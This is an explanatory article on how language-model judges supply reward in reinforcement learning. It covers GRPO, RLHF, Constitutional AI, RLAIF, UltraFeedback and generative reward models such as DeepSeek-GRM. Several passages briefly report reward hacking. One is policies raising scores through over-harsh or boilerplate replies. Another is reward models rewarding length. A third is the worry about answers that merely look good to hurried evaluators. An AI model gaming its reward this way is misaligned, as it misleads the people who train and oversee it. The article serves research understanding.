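# Language-model judges as a source of reward: generative reward models, rubric-graded reinforcement learning and the safety origins of AI feedback

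## How a language model is trained on scores, and where a judge fits in

AI feedback means training a language model on a language model's judgements of its outputs. The judge is usually a different model, though a model can also grade itself. The name comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wanted an assistant that would handle harmful requests well without people having to label harmful answers. They still used human labels for helpfulness. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a different sort of goal, and used one language model's grades to make another better at medicine and science. If one model's verdicts can train another to reason or write code, is AI feedback still a safety technique?

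Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of unlabelled text. It then knows a great deal but is not especially inclined to answer questions. Post-training is everything after that, which the survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025) describes as refining and adapting the model for specific tasks or user requirements. Part of post-training is imitation, in which people write good answers and the model learns to reproduce them. Another large part is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from scores.

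### One step of reinforcement learning

The model being trained is called the *policy*. In each training step, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, which differ because each word is chosen partly at random. A grader gives each response a number, the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with new prompts. The policy never has to see a correct answer. The reward is its only feedback, so the source of the reward matters a great deal.

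*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training an early version of the model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions and 16 responses to each question, so the training involved more than five million graded responses.

A raw score isn't much use alone, since 0.6 might be a triumph on a hard question and a failure on an easy one. The algorithm needs a baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as big as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second model and uses the other responses to the same question instead. Take a response's reward, subtract the average reward of its group, and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure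 of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the response's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Suppose 4 of 16 responses to a maths problem are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In the basic version, every word of a response gets the same advantage, including the bad sentences in a good answer. Two further terms restrain changes to the policy. One limits how much a single update can gain by making a response more or less likely, and the other penalises the policy for moving away from a reference copy of itself.

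If all 16 responses get the same reward, the formula gives each an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, even if all 16 were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the related point that the policy learns little from a group when the reward function gives most of its responses the same score. The advantages depend only on the order and relative spacing of the scores, so adding a constant to every score in the group changes nothing, and a uniformly harsh judge trains the same policy as a uniformly lenient one.

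Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise in the grading. Four responses with rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 get exactly the same advantages as four with 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so noise of a hundredth of a point can change the policy as much as a real difference in quality.

### Four sources of reward

In one example prompt, a user writes that their 74-year-old father, who takes blood thinners, banged his head on a cupboard this morning and feels fine, and asks whether he needs a doctor. In another, a coding agent gets a copy of an open-source library and a bug report that the date parser crashes on 29 February.

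The oldest way to score the responses is to ask people which they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives the reward from those preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors at OpenAI, who ranked model outputs for some 33,000 prompts. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without this training. But the quality of a preference depends on the person who holds it. A doctor comparing two answers about the head injury would want the father examined today, because blood thinners raise the risk of a slow bleed inside the skull. A layperson might well prefer the answer that sounds reassuring. An experienced programmer could review the date-parser fix, but it would take time, and no team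 will review five million such fixes.

For that reason RLHF in practice puts a *scalar reward model* between the people and the policy. This is a language model that developers have altered to output a single number for a response, with no written reasoning. They train it on the human comparisons, usually with a rule named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, in which the gap between two responses' numbers determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the first:

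$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

A gap of 2 corresponds to a chance of about 88%. Once trained, the model can score any response to either prompt in a fraction of a second, but it can't give a reason for the score. The comparisons may have trained it to favor long, tidy answers, and Gunjal and colleagues list length and formatting quirks among the superficial features that such models tend to overfit. A confident, nicely laid-out answer that doesn't take the blood thinners into account could score well. A scalar reward model also doesn't run code, so it scores the patch by how it looks.

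A program can do better on the second prompt by applying the patch, running the library's tests and returning pass or fail. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A correct response earned a reward of 10, and any other response earned 0. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a short program can check. Adding a reward model's scores to the check made results worse. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without getting better at the task. With rule-based rewards alone, its R1-Zero model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American maths competition. On the head injury, however, a program has nothing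 to compare the answer with. The case could be turned into a multiple-choice question, but then the policy would learn to choose an option rather than write its own answer.

The remaining source is a *judge*, a language model that compares or scores outputs. It can be an ordinary model given suitable instructions or one trained for the job. Wolfe's overview of the field, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes the usual arrangements, in which the judge picks the better of two responses, scores a single response, or scores it with a reference answer for comparison. Developers can also give the judge a list of criteria. For the father's head injury, these might include advising an examination today, naming the danger signs, and asking which drug he takes. A string-matching program could not check these reliably because the advice can be phrased in so many ways. For the date parser, a judge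 reading the patch might detect that it only special-cases 29 February and leaves the leap-year logic broken, but tests should be used to check whether the code runs.

Judges make mistakes, and they cost money. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, priced the grading of 1,000 medical tasks at $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, which marked one criterion at a time, and at $0.45 with the small open model Gemma 4 26B, which marked up to three. They didn't train a policy on the Opus grades, so these figures compare only price. They did train policies on the grades of cheaper judges and a few expensive ones. On one medical test, a policy trained on Gemma's grades scored 0.45 and one trained on those of the much more expensive Grok 4.20 scored 0.46. A third, trained on grades from GPT oss 20B, scored only 0.37, even though that judge agreed with the reference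 graders more often than Grok did. A possible reason is that GRPO trains the policy on how a judge spaces the responses within a group, which agreement on single criteria doesn't measure. Plesner and colleagues raise this point but don't claim to have shown that it explains their results. They also found that a judge can be too weak, since training with a very weak one left their smallest policy well below where it had started.

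One of these sources is often used to build another. To reward helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of responses. It ran each comparison four times with the order shuffled, averaged the judgments and kept only the clear cases. It then trained a scalar reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs and used that model to score the policy. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) covers both this arrangement and the simpler one in which the judge scores the policy directly. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, therefore separates the source of the feedback from the form of the reward model. DeepSeek's helpfulness model is a scalar model trained on AI preferences.

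### What programmatic checks leave ungraded

Checks are reliable, but models aren't trained on them alone, mostly because checks can grade so few of the tasks people bring. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors sort the prompts that customers were sending to OpenAI's models. Open-ended generation made up 45.6%, and brainstorming, chat, rewriting, summarising and open questions made up most of the rest. Classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text, the categories where an answer key is easiest to imagine, together made up 8%. The sample predates ChatGPT and coding agents, so the mix today is surely different, but there is still no answer key for requests such as a eulogy or a plan for a difficult meeting.

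Open-ended requests lack an answer key, and scoring responses to them as pass or fail also loses information. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that such a request can have many valid answers, and that a response may satisfy some parts of the request and not others. *Grad2Reward* (2026) notes that medical consultation has no standard answers and that evaluating it typically takes human experts, who are scarce and expensive.

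Even code, the standard example of a task with automatic checks, can be only partly checked by them. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches that AI agents had written for a well-known coding benchmark. The maintainers didn't know which patches were by people and which by AI. About half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' rejecting about a third of the human patches that had in fact been accepted. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what current models can do. OpenAI's *Separating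 signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited a harder benchmark and found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct code because it didn't match details missing from the prompt, and others passed incomplete fixes. Both studies looked at tests used for evaluation, but a policy trained on tests like these will learn from the same errors.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that the benefits of training on maths carry over to other tasks only up to a point. The study varied the prompts and the source of reward separately. Gains in maths and code barely depended on either, and training on chat prompts with a reward model improved maths nearly as much as training on maths with a verifier. Gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and with a verifier they levelled off whatever the prompts were. This suggests that more maths problems won't make up the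 shortfall on open-ended tasks. The experiments used small models and learned reward models, so they support learned scoring in general and not judges in particular.

### Capability training and safety training

The formula for the advantage is the same whatever the reward measures, so the same training step, with the same judge, can make a model better at diagnosis or less willing to explain how to make a nerve agent. Capability training therefore differs from safety training in its aim. It is meant to make a model better at tasks, while safety training is meant to make it less harmful or keep it more reliably within intended limits.

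The written criteria don't settle the matter either. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the general principles of Constitutional AI and the checklist for a single medical question as the same mathematical object. Both state what a developer wants from a response, the principles before the developer sees the prompt and the checklist afterward. That seems right as a description of the mechanism, though the two could still serve quite different purposes.

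Some developers reward safety and helpfulness separately. DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labelled safe or unsafe. It assigned each general query to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, so each response received only one kind of reward. OpenAI combined the two for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises an unsafe response in proportion to the severity of the problem and also credits helpfulness, so a single answer to a borderline request is scored on both.

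In the head injury example, a single criterion can serve both aims. An answer that tells the family to wait and see is bad medical advice, and it could also get someone killed. When a judge marks that answer down, the resulting update makes the policy's medical advice both better and safer. Gunjal and colleagues list safety among the things a good rubric should cover, along with factual accuracy, completeness and style.

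## The first AI feedback, and how far it was limited to safety

Before Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained its assistant to be harmless using the judgements of paid crowdworkers, who compared responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The workers tended to reward evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant learned to answer that it couldn't respond, and after one objectionable question it could keep doing so for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would decline and explain why. They also wanted to be able to change the training goal without collecting new labels, and to write that goal down in a form people could read, since nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of individual preferences.

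### How Constitutional AI works

The process starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained by RLHF on helpfulness alone, so it would go along with most harmful requests. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. People had written 42,496 of them and a language model the rest. The researchers then told the assistant to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and after that to rewrite the answer without it. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The assistant then points out that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy, and rewrites its answer to advise against it.

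They repeated this four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 pairs of instructions at random. They called these pairs principles, and together the principles make up the "constitution" of the title. People wrote all of them, whereas some later judges write their own.

The researchers found that many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions usually removed the harmful content anyway. Large models did almost as well when told to revise without writing a critique first. The researchers kept the critique step mainly because it might show some of the model's reasoning.

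The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pre-trained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers from the original assistant so that the model would remain useful. Reinforcement learning could therefore start from a model that already behaved roughly as intended.

Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a second model, usually a plain pre-trained one, judged them. The judge read the conversation, a principle and the two responses, labelled A and B. Under one principle, it had to choose the less harmful response, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers used the probabilities that the judge gave to the two options as the label, such as 70–30, instead of recording only its choice. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

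Finally, the researchers trained a scalar reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, on the AI's harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons. They then trained the policy against that model with reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. The judge had labelled the harmlessness data beforehand and did not score the policy during reinforcement learning.

In a variant, the judge reasoned in writing before choosing. The researchers used the helpful assistant as the judge, since it wrote better reasoning than the pre-trained model, and told it to think step by step. After reasoning, however, it put nearly all the probability on the answer it had reached. Policies trained on such confident labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited every label to between 40% and 60%.

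### How well the judge and the policy did

Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could judge responses, using 438 pairs that Anthropic's researchers had written and ranked. About half came from an earlier test on which models already scored well over 90%. The other 217 were harder and mostly concerned subtle harms, including cases where an evasive answer should rank below one that was harmless and helpful. The language models answered all the pairs as multiple-choice questions, and the researchers compared the results with those of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

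Written reasoning made the larger language models significantly more accurate, and averaging over five samples of reasoning improved accuracy slightly further. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with the preference models. That was encouraging for a judge with no training on human harmlessness labels. But the researchers' own opinions determined the correct answers, and most of the new questions were about harm, so the test provided little evidence about whether a model could judge a summary, let alone a proof.

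Crowdworkers evaluated the trained policies in conversations where two models each offered a reply and the worker picked one. The researchers turned 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. At a given level of helpfulness, the policies trained with AI labels were less harmful than those trained with human labels, and they were almost never evasive. When the judge wrote out its reasoning, the resulting policy was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

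The comparison between human and AI labels was uneven, though. The researchers had told the crowdworkers in the new tests to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The human labels used to train the rival policy were collected before workers had this instruction, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably rewarded evasion. Part of the advantage may therefore come from a better statement of what the researchers wanted, rather than from a better labeller. That also counts in the method's favour, because rewriting 16 principles is much cheaper than collecting a new set of human labels.

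When trained for too long, the policy also learned to raise its reward by being overly harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or by adding boilerplate telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reworded some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and this seemed to help.

### What exactly was limited to safety

AI supplied all the harmlessness labels, and humans supplied all the helpfulness labels. Even the initial assistant's helpfulness came from people, so it is accurate to describe the AI feedback in this experiment as limited to safety.

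Bai and colleagues say in a footnote that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They used no human labels for harmlessness because they wanted to demonstrate that the technique worked, and a mixture would have made it hard to tell what the AI labels contributed. This doesn't explain why they used no AI labels for helpfulness. In the one sentence of the paper's discussion that addresses this, they say they expected helpfulness without human feedback to be possible, starting from a pre-trained model and extensive prompting, but left it for future work. They also called their methods "very general" and suggested using them to change a model's writing style, tone or personality.

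Even the harmlessness labels reflected more than harm. Three of the judge's 16 principles mention helpfulness, and one calls for the response that is "the most helpful, honest, and harmless". Two others call only for good manners, such as a thoughtful and cordial answer. Since all the comparisons came from prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, the judge never compared two recipes or two explanations of inflation. Extending the method to such comparisons would have required changing only the prompts and the principles.

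The abstract describes the whole project as training a harmless assistant "through self-improvement". The improvement was in harmlessness, although the term suggests something broader than safety. It was also only loosely self-improvement, because the model critiqued and rewrote its own answers in the first stage, but a separate pre-trained model usually served as the judge in the second.

### AI labels for summaries and helpful answers

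Constitutional AI left open whether AI labels were as good as human ones, and whether they would work for anything besides harmlessness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) tested both. The Google researchers took three sets of response pairs that people had already labelled: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpful dialogues and Anthropic's harmless dialogues. They had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label the pairs afresh. Then they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a policy that started from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

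The judge first explained which response was better and then gave a probability for each. Judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, and this bias is strongest in small judges. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

People then compared the policies' outputs. The baseline in the table is the starting model, before any reinforcement learning.

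| Share of comparisons won, as judged by people | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback from a judge the size of the policy, against the baseline | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scoring by a small judge, against the baseline | 74% | 66% |

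On both tasks, the differences between human and AI feedback were not statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, raters marked each response as harmless or not. The policy trained on AI labels gave harmless responses 88% of the time, against 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. AI feedback therefore had its clearest advantage on harmlessness, but it was also good enough to replace human labels on the other two tasks. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI feedback cost less than a tenth as much as human feedback.

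Both kinds of training made responses longer, which can sway human raters, although the policies still beat the baseline after a correction for length. The judge agreed with the human preference on 78% of summary pairs, which the researchers compared with the 73–77% rate at which people agree with one another. But they had kept only pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, and these were presumably easier. Written reasoning helped the judge less than it had in Constitutional AI, adding 1.4 points of agreement on summaries with the basic prompt. Averaging over several samples of reasoning reduced agreement, though it had given Bai and colleagues a small boost.

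Lee and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with a judge the same size as the policy, PaLM 2 XS, because the earlier judge was much larger and the policy might merely have been absorbing its knowledge. The smaller judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. Yet people preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the larger judge, and the difference was not statistically significant. The judge and the policy were still not the same model, because the policy had received extra training on Reddit summaries.

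The last experiment did away with the reward model. A reward model learns from the starting policy's responses, so it becomes less reliable as training changes how the policy writes. In direct RLAIF, the judge scores each new response itself. The researchers asked it for a rating from 1 to 10 and, instead of taking the single most likely number, weighted every rating by its probability:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

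Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $P(i \mid y, x)$ the probability that the judge gives rating $i$. If the judge gives a 7 with probability 60% and an 8 with probability 40%, the score is 7.4. The researchers then rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1. The weighting allows finer distinctions than whole-number ratings do.

Direct scoring worked at least as well as the longer procedure. For summaries, people preferred the policy trained on direct scores to the one trained through a reward model 60% of the time, with the same small judge used for both. For helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the starting policy, and training still produced a model that people preferred to the original in 66% of comparisons. This was full self-grading, unlike Constitutional AI's second stage. Lee and colleagues tried neither the small judge nor direct scoring on harmlessness, so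 the parts of their work that most resemble current practice did not involve safety training.

They did want to keep AI labels out of high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, where they wrote that trained human experts should remain the gold standard. A year later, medicine was one of the two subjects of *Rubrics as Rewards*.

### Did it begin with harmlessness?

Lee and colleagues credit Constitutional AI with the first use of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, but OpenAI had trained models to find fault with text six months earlier. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) deals mainly with summaries that answer a question about a passage. In one example, a model summarised the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story takes place in a video game. People found about 50% more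 flaws in such answers when they had the model's critiques. Large models could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries.

The work by Saunders and colleagues had little to do with toxic or dangerous content, but it didn't use AI feedback as a reward or other training signal. The models learned to critique by imitating human examples, and their critiques were shown to human evaluators or used to rewrite the answer. Bai and colleagues call such work very similar to their own critique-and-revision stage, so half of Constitutional AI had a close predecessor in a task unrelated to harm.

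Saunders and colleagues did have another kind of safety motive. They were working on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check, and they worried that a model might learn to produce answers that look good to a hurried evaluator but are subtly wrong. Similarly, the first motivation Bai and colleagues list is using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. The early work was only partly about safety in the narrow sense of keeping a model from saying harmful things, but if safety includes keeping people able to supervise capable models, both papers were about it from the start and a better summary counts as a safety result.

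*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which appeared within a few months of Constitutional AI, used AI feedback for a reason other than safety. Some goals, such as being a "versatile" negotiator, are easy to describe but hard to turn into a formula. Kwon, Xie and colleagues described the goal to GPT-3 or showed it a few examples, gave it a text record of what an agent had done, and asked whether the agent had met the goal. A yes became a reward of 1 and a no became 0, with no reward model in between, so the paper already contained the basic idea of direct scoring.

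In one task, an agent bargained over books, hats and balls, and the researchers wanted it to bargain in a particular style, such as stubborn or competitive. Agents trained on GPT-3's verdicts showed the intended style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true reward and 33% for agents trained on the verdicts of a small conventional classifier, which had learned from the same three examples. Ten people also chose their own styles. On a five-point scale, they gave agents trained for their chosen style an average of 3.7 and agents trained for the opposite style 1.6.

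*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024) calls the study by Kwon and colleagues the first to use large language models in designing rewards for reinforcement learning agents. This doesn't really conflict with the credit given to Constitutional AI, because Kwon and colleagues trained small game-playing agents, while Bai and colleagues trained a language model. The use of AI feedback as a reward for training language models seems to have started with harmlessness, but the idea of a language model as a general-purpose reward function dates from about the same time.

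### When general-purpose use began

This changed in 2023, when Lee and colleagues showed that AI labels could stand in for human ones on ordinary tasks, though only one task at a time. In October, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) argued in *UltraFeedback* that existing AI feedback was too narrow to improve a general assistant, and published a much broader dataset. For each of 63,967 instructions from six public sources, they collected responses from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, gave a written reason for each grade, and wrote a separate critique. This produced more than a million pieces of feedback.

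Constitutional AI used AI labels only for harm. Less than a year later, UltraFeedback, then the largest public collection of AI preferences, covered nearly everything except harm. Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety-oriented conversations, and warned that models trained on the data could still produce toxic or unethical responses. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls UltraFeedback the first prominent dataset of synthetic preferences.

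Lambert also attributes the timing to models becoming reliable judges only with the GPT-4 generation. That fits the change in scale, though Lee and colleagues got useful rewards from a judge that was often wrong. AI feedback also didn't fully replace human feedback. According to Lambert, academic studies find that AI preferences perform about as well as human ones, but leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

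Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on their data and some human preferences, then used it to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model. The chat model's average win rate against OpenAI's older models rose from 53% to 70%. Because GPT-4 had both provided the training feedback and judged this test, the researchers had people check 266 of the comparisons. The averages were close, with the new model winning 64% of the time according to people and 67% according to GPT-4, but the results differed more on individual benchmarks. On one, the new model won 61% of the time according to GPT-4 and 46% according to people, while on another, people rated it more favorably than GPT-4 did.

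Training a chat model to be better liked does not necessarily make it more capable. On standard tests of knowledge and reading comprehension, which have fixed answers, the same training raised the average from 63.3% to 64.3%. Cui and colleagues observed that human feedback likewise makes responses more agreeable without adding much ability. Their model still trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo in maths and code, and they suspected that its base model was too weak and that the feedback data contained too little maths and code.

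## Generative reward models: judges that reason before they score

Constitutional AI and UltraFeedback used AI judgements to train a scalar reward model, which then scored the policy's outputs. Such a model gives a score without writing out any reasoning, so it leaves much of a language model's ability unused. Language models make fewer mistakes in long calculations when they write out the steps, and doing so should also help them check calculations. Since 2024, researchers have put considerable work into training judges that write out their reasoning before they score.

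*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models into three designs. A scalar model outputs only a number. A critique-plus-scalar model writes a critique and then outputs a number separately. A generative reward model outputs only text, which includes its verdict, and a simple rule extracts the reward from that text. A judge of any design can either score each response or pick the better of two.

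A scalar model gives the same response the same number every time, so repeating the judgement adds no information. A generative judge chooses its words partly at random, so its judgements can differ, and a developer can gain some accuracy by sampling several and combining them. Critique-plus-scalar models, a compromise between the two, have mostly disappointed. When Liu and colleagues sampled one eight times, its average benchmark score rose by only 0.3 points, because the number barely moved even when the critique changed a great deal. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of judge trained on the same preference data. With one base model, a plain scalar model scored 77.3 on a standard test and two critique-plus-scalar models scored 77.3 and 75.6, while a judge that reasoned and then gave a verdict in words scored 85.3. With another base model and dataset, critiques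 did improve the scalar model's score, but by a point at most.

Comparing two responses is often easier than scoring one, and nearly all public preference data consists of pairs. But GRPO needs a number for every response in a group. With 16 responses, a judge that only compares pairs needs 120 comparisons to compare every pair, and it can't grade a single response on its own. Scoring the responses separately takes only 16 judgements, but whole-number scores are coarse, so two responses of different quality can easily both get a 7.

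### The probability of "Yes"

Much of the later work starts from Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*. They asked a language model whether a solution was correct and used the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward:

$$r(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ the proposed solution and $I$ the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". To train this verifier, the researchers showed it correct and incorrect solutions, each followed by the right word, "Yes" or "No". This is ordinary next-word prediction, so the model keeps its ability to write. At the same time, they trained it to write correct solutions, on the theory that learning to solve problems and learning to check solutions help each other.

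In a second version, the verifier writes a rationale $v$ before it answers. Any one rationale may contain a mistake, so Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 and averaged the results:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v^{(i)}, I), \qquad K = 32$$

They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities rather than counting votes.

One of their examples shows how the rationale helps the verifier catch an error. The problem is to find how much Tim saves when he cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off as a bundle. The right answer is $34. The solution being graded missed the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and got $42. A scalar verifier gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the $16 price in its rationale and gave the solution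 0.0015. Its scores were less decisive on harder material. It gave 0.438 to a solution to a competition problem that contained an algebra error, while the scalar verifier gave 0.827.

An older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote the training rationales. Zhang and colleagues showed it a correct solution for comparison while it wrote, then kept only the rationales that reached the right verdict. Filtering by verdict alone would not have been enough, because a random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. The verifier never saw the reference solutions.

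The researchers tested the verifier by best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions and the verifier picks one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. On competition problems, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had been trained only on the grade-school ones. The GSM8K result beat GPT-4 in 2024, but the test is now far too easy to separate leading models. Because best-of-N selection only improves the choice among existing solutions, it doesn't show how well a policy would learn from the same scores.

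### Training a judge on its own reasoning

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, judge pairs of responses and write its own rationales. Just asking for an explanation and taking the majority of 32 verdicts raised its accuracy on held-out pairs from 52% to 68%, but scalar models trained on the same data reached 73–74%.

The researchers then trained the judge only on explanations that had led to the labelled verdict, but accuracy stayed at 67%. It rose to 73.9% when they also used explanations that had led to the wrong verdict, so that the judge could learn from the contrast. They did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one without a separate reward model. The trained judges matched the scalar models on familiar kinds of prompt, but outperformed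 them by 10% to 45% on unfamiliar ones.

In one test, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge described the longer list favorably as more comprehensive. The trained judge also noted the extra detail, but chose the shorter answer because the user had asked for two species.

Mahan and colleagues present their method as combining human and AI feedback, with human preferences training a judge that then supplies preferences of its own. But their main training set was UltraFeedback, whose grades came from GPT-4, so in that experiment the judge was learning to agree with another language model.

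Huang and colleagues also found that a judge learns better from bad examples as well as good ones. They began with only 707 preference pairs, each of which the untrained judge had gotten wrong at least once in three tries. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for these pairs. They then trained the judge further, either on contrasting good and bad reasoning or by GRPO with a reward for the right verdict. Training on correct reasoning alone again did worse. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, so they didn't reward it. They also had the judge rate how strongly it preferred the better response on a scale of 1 to 3, because its ratings drifted to the extremes on finer scales.

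### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, scores and votes

Liu and colleagues, working mainly at DeepSeek, wanted one judge that could score any number of responses to any kind of request. Their DeepSeek-GRM-27B, from April 2025, started as Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. After reading a prompt and its responses, the judge writes principles, the criteria that should count for this request. It then writes a critique based on them and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts.

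They trace the use of principles to Constitutional AI, but DeepSeek-GRM writes its own, for any subject.

Writing its own principles did not help GPT-4o at first. Its score on a set of hard chat comparisons was 76.1 without principles and 75.9 with them, and its instruction-following score went from 56.0 to 55.6. Gemma improved on the chat comparisons, from 59.1 to 64.0, but not on instruction-following. Liu and colleagues then kept only those of GPT-4o's principles that had led to the correct verdict. With these, both models improved on both tests, and Gemma's chat score reached 68.0. Some of that improvement may have come from using the correct verdicts to choose the principles. New responses have no known correct verdict, so the judge had to learn to write good principles without that help.

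Training took two stages. The researchers collected judgements from existing models, threw out any that put the wrong response on top, dropped questions that the models always got right, and fine-tuned the judge on the rest. For some judgements they revealed the best response beforehand, but the critiques written with this hint sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage was GRPO, with the judge in the position of the policy:

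$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the best response gets the highest score} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When there is only one response, its score has to match the label exactly. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with preference labels as the answer key instead of solutions to maths problems. Nothing rewards the principles or the critique directly, so they improve only as far as they lead to the right ranking. The principles do seem to matter, because the judge's benchmark average fell from 69.9 to 67.5 without them.

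To get more out of the trained judge, Liu and colleagues sampled it up to 32 times and added up the scores:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Here $S_{i,j}$ is the score that judgement $j$ gives to response $i$, and $k$ is the number of judgements. If three judgements give one response 7, 8 and 7 and another 7, 6 and 6, the totals are 22 and 19, although the first judgement scored them equally. Each judgement uses new principles and a new order of responses, so the sum covers more points of view and cancels some of the position bias.

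Including poor judgements makes the combined score worse, so the best version of DeepSeek-GRM counts only the half of the judgements that a second model, the meta reward model, rates highest. The meta reward model is trained to predict whether a judgement ranked the responses correctly. It is a scalar model, so this version of DeepSeek-GRM is not purely generative.

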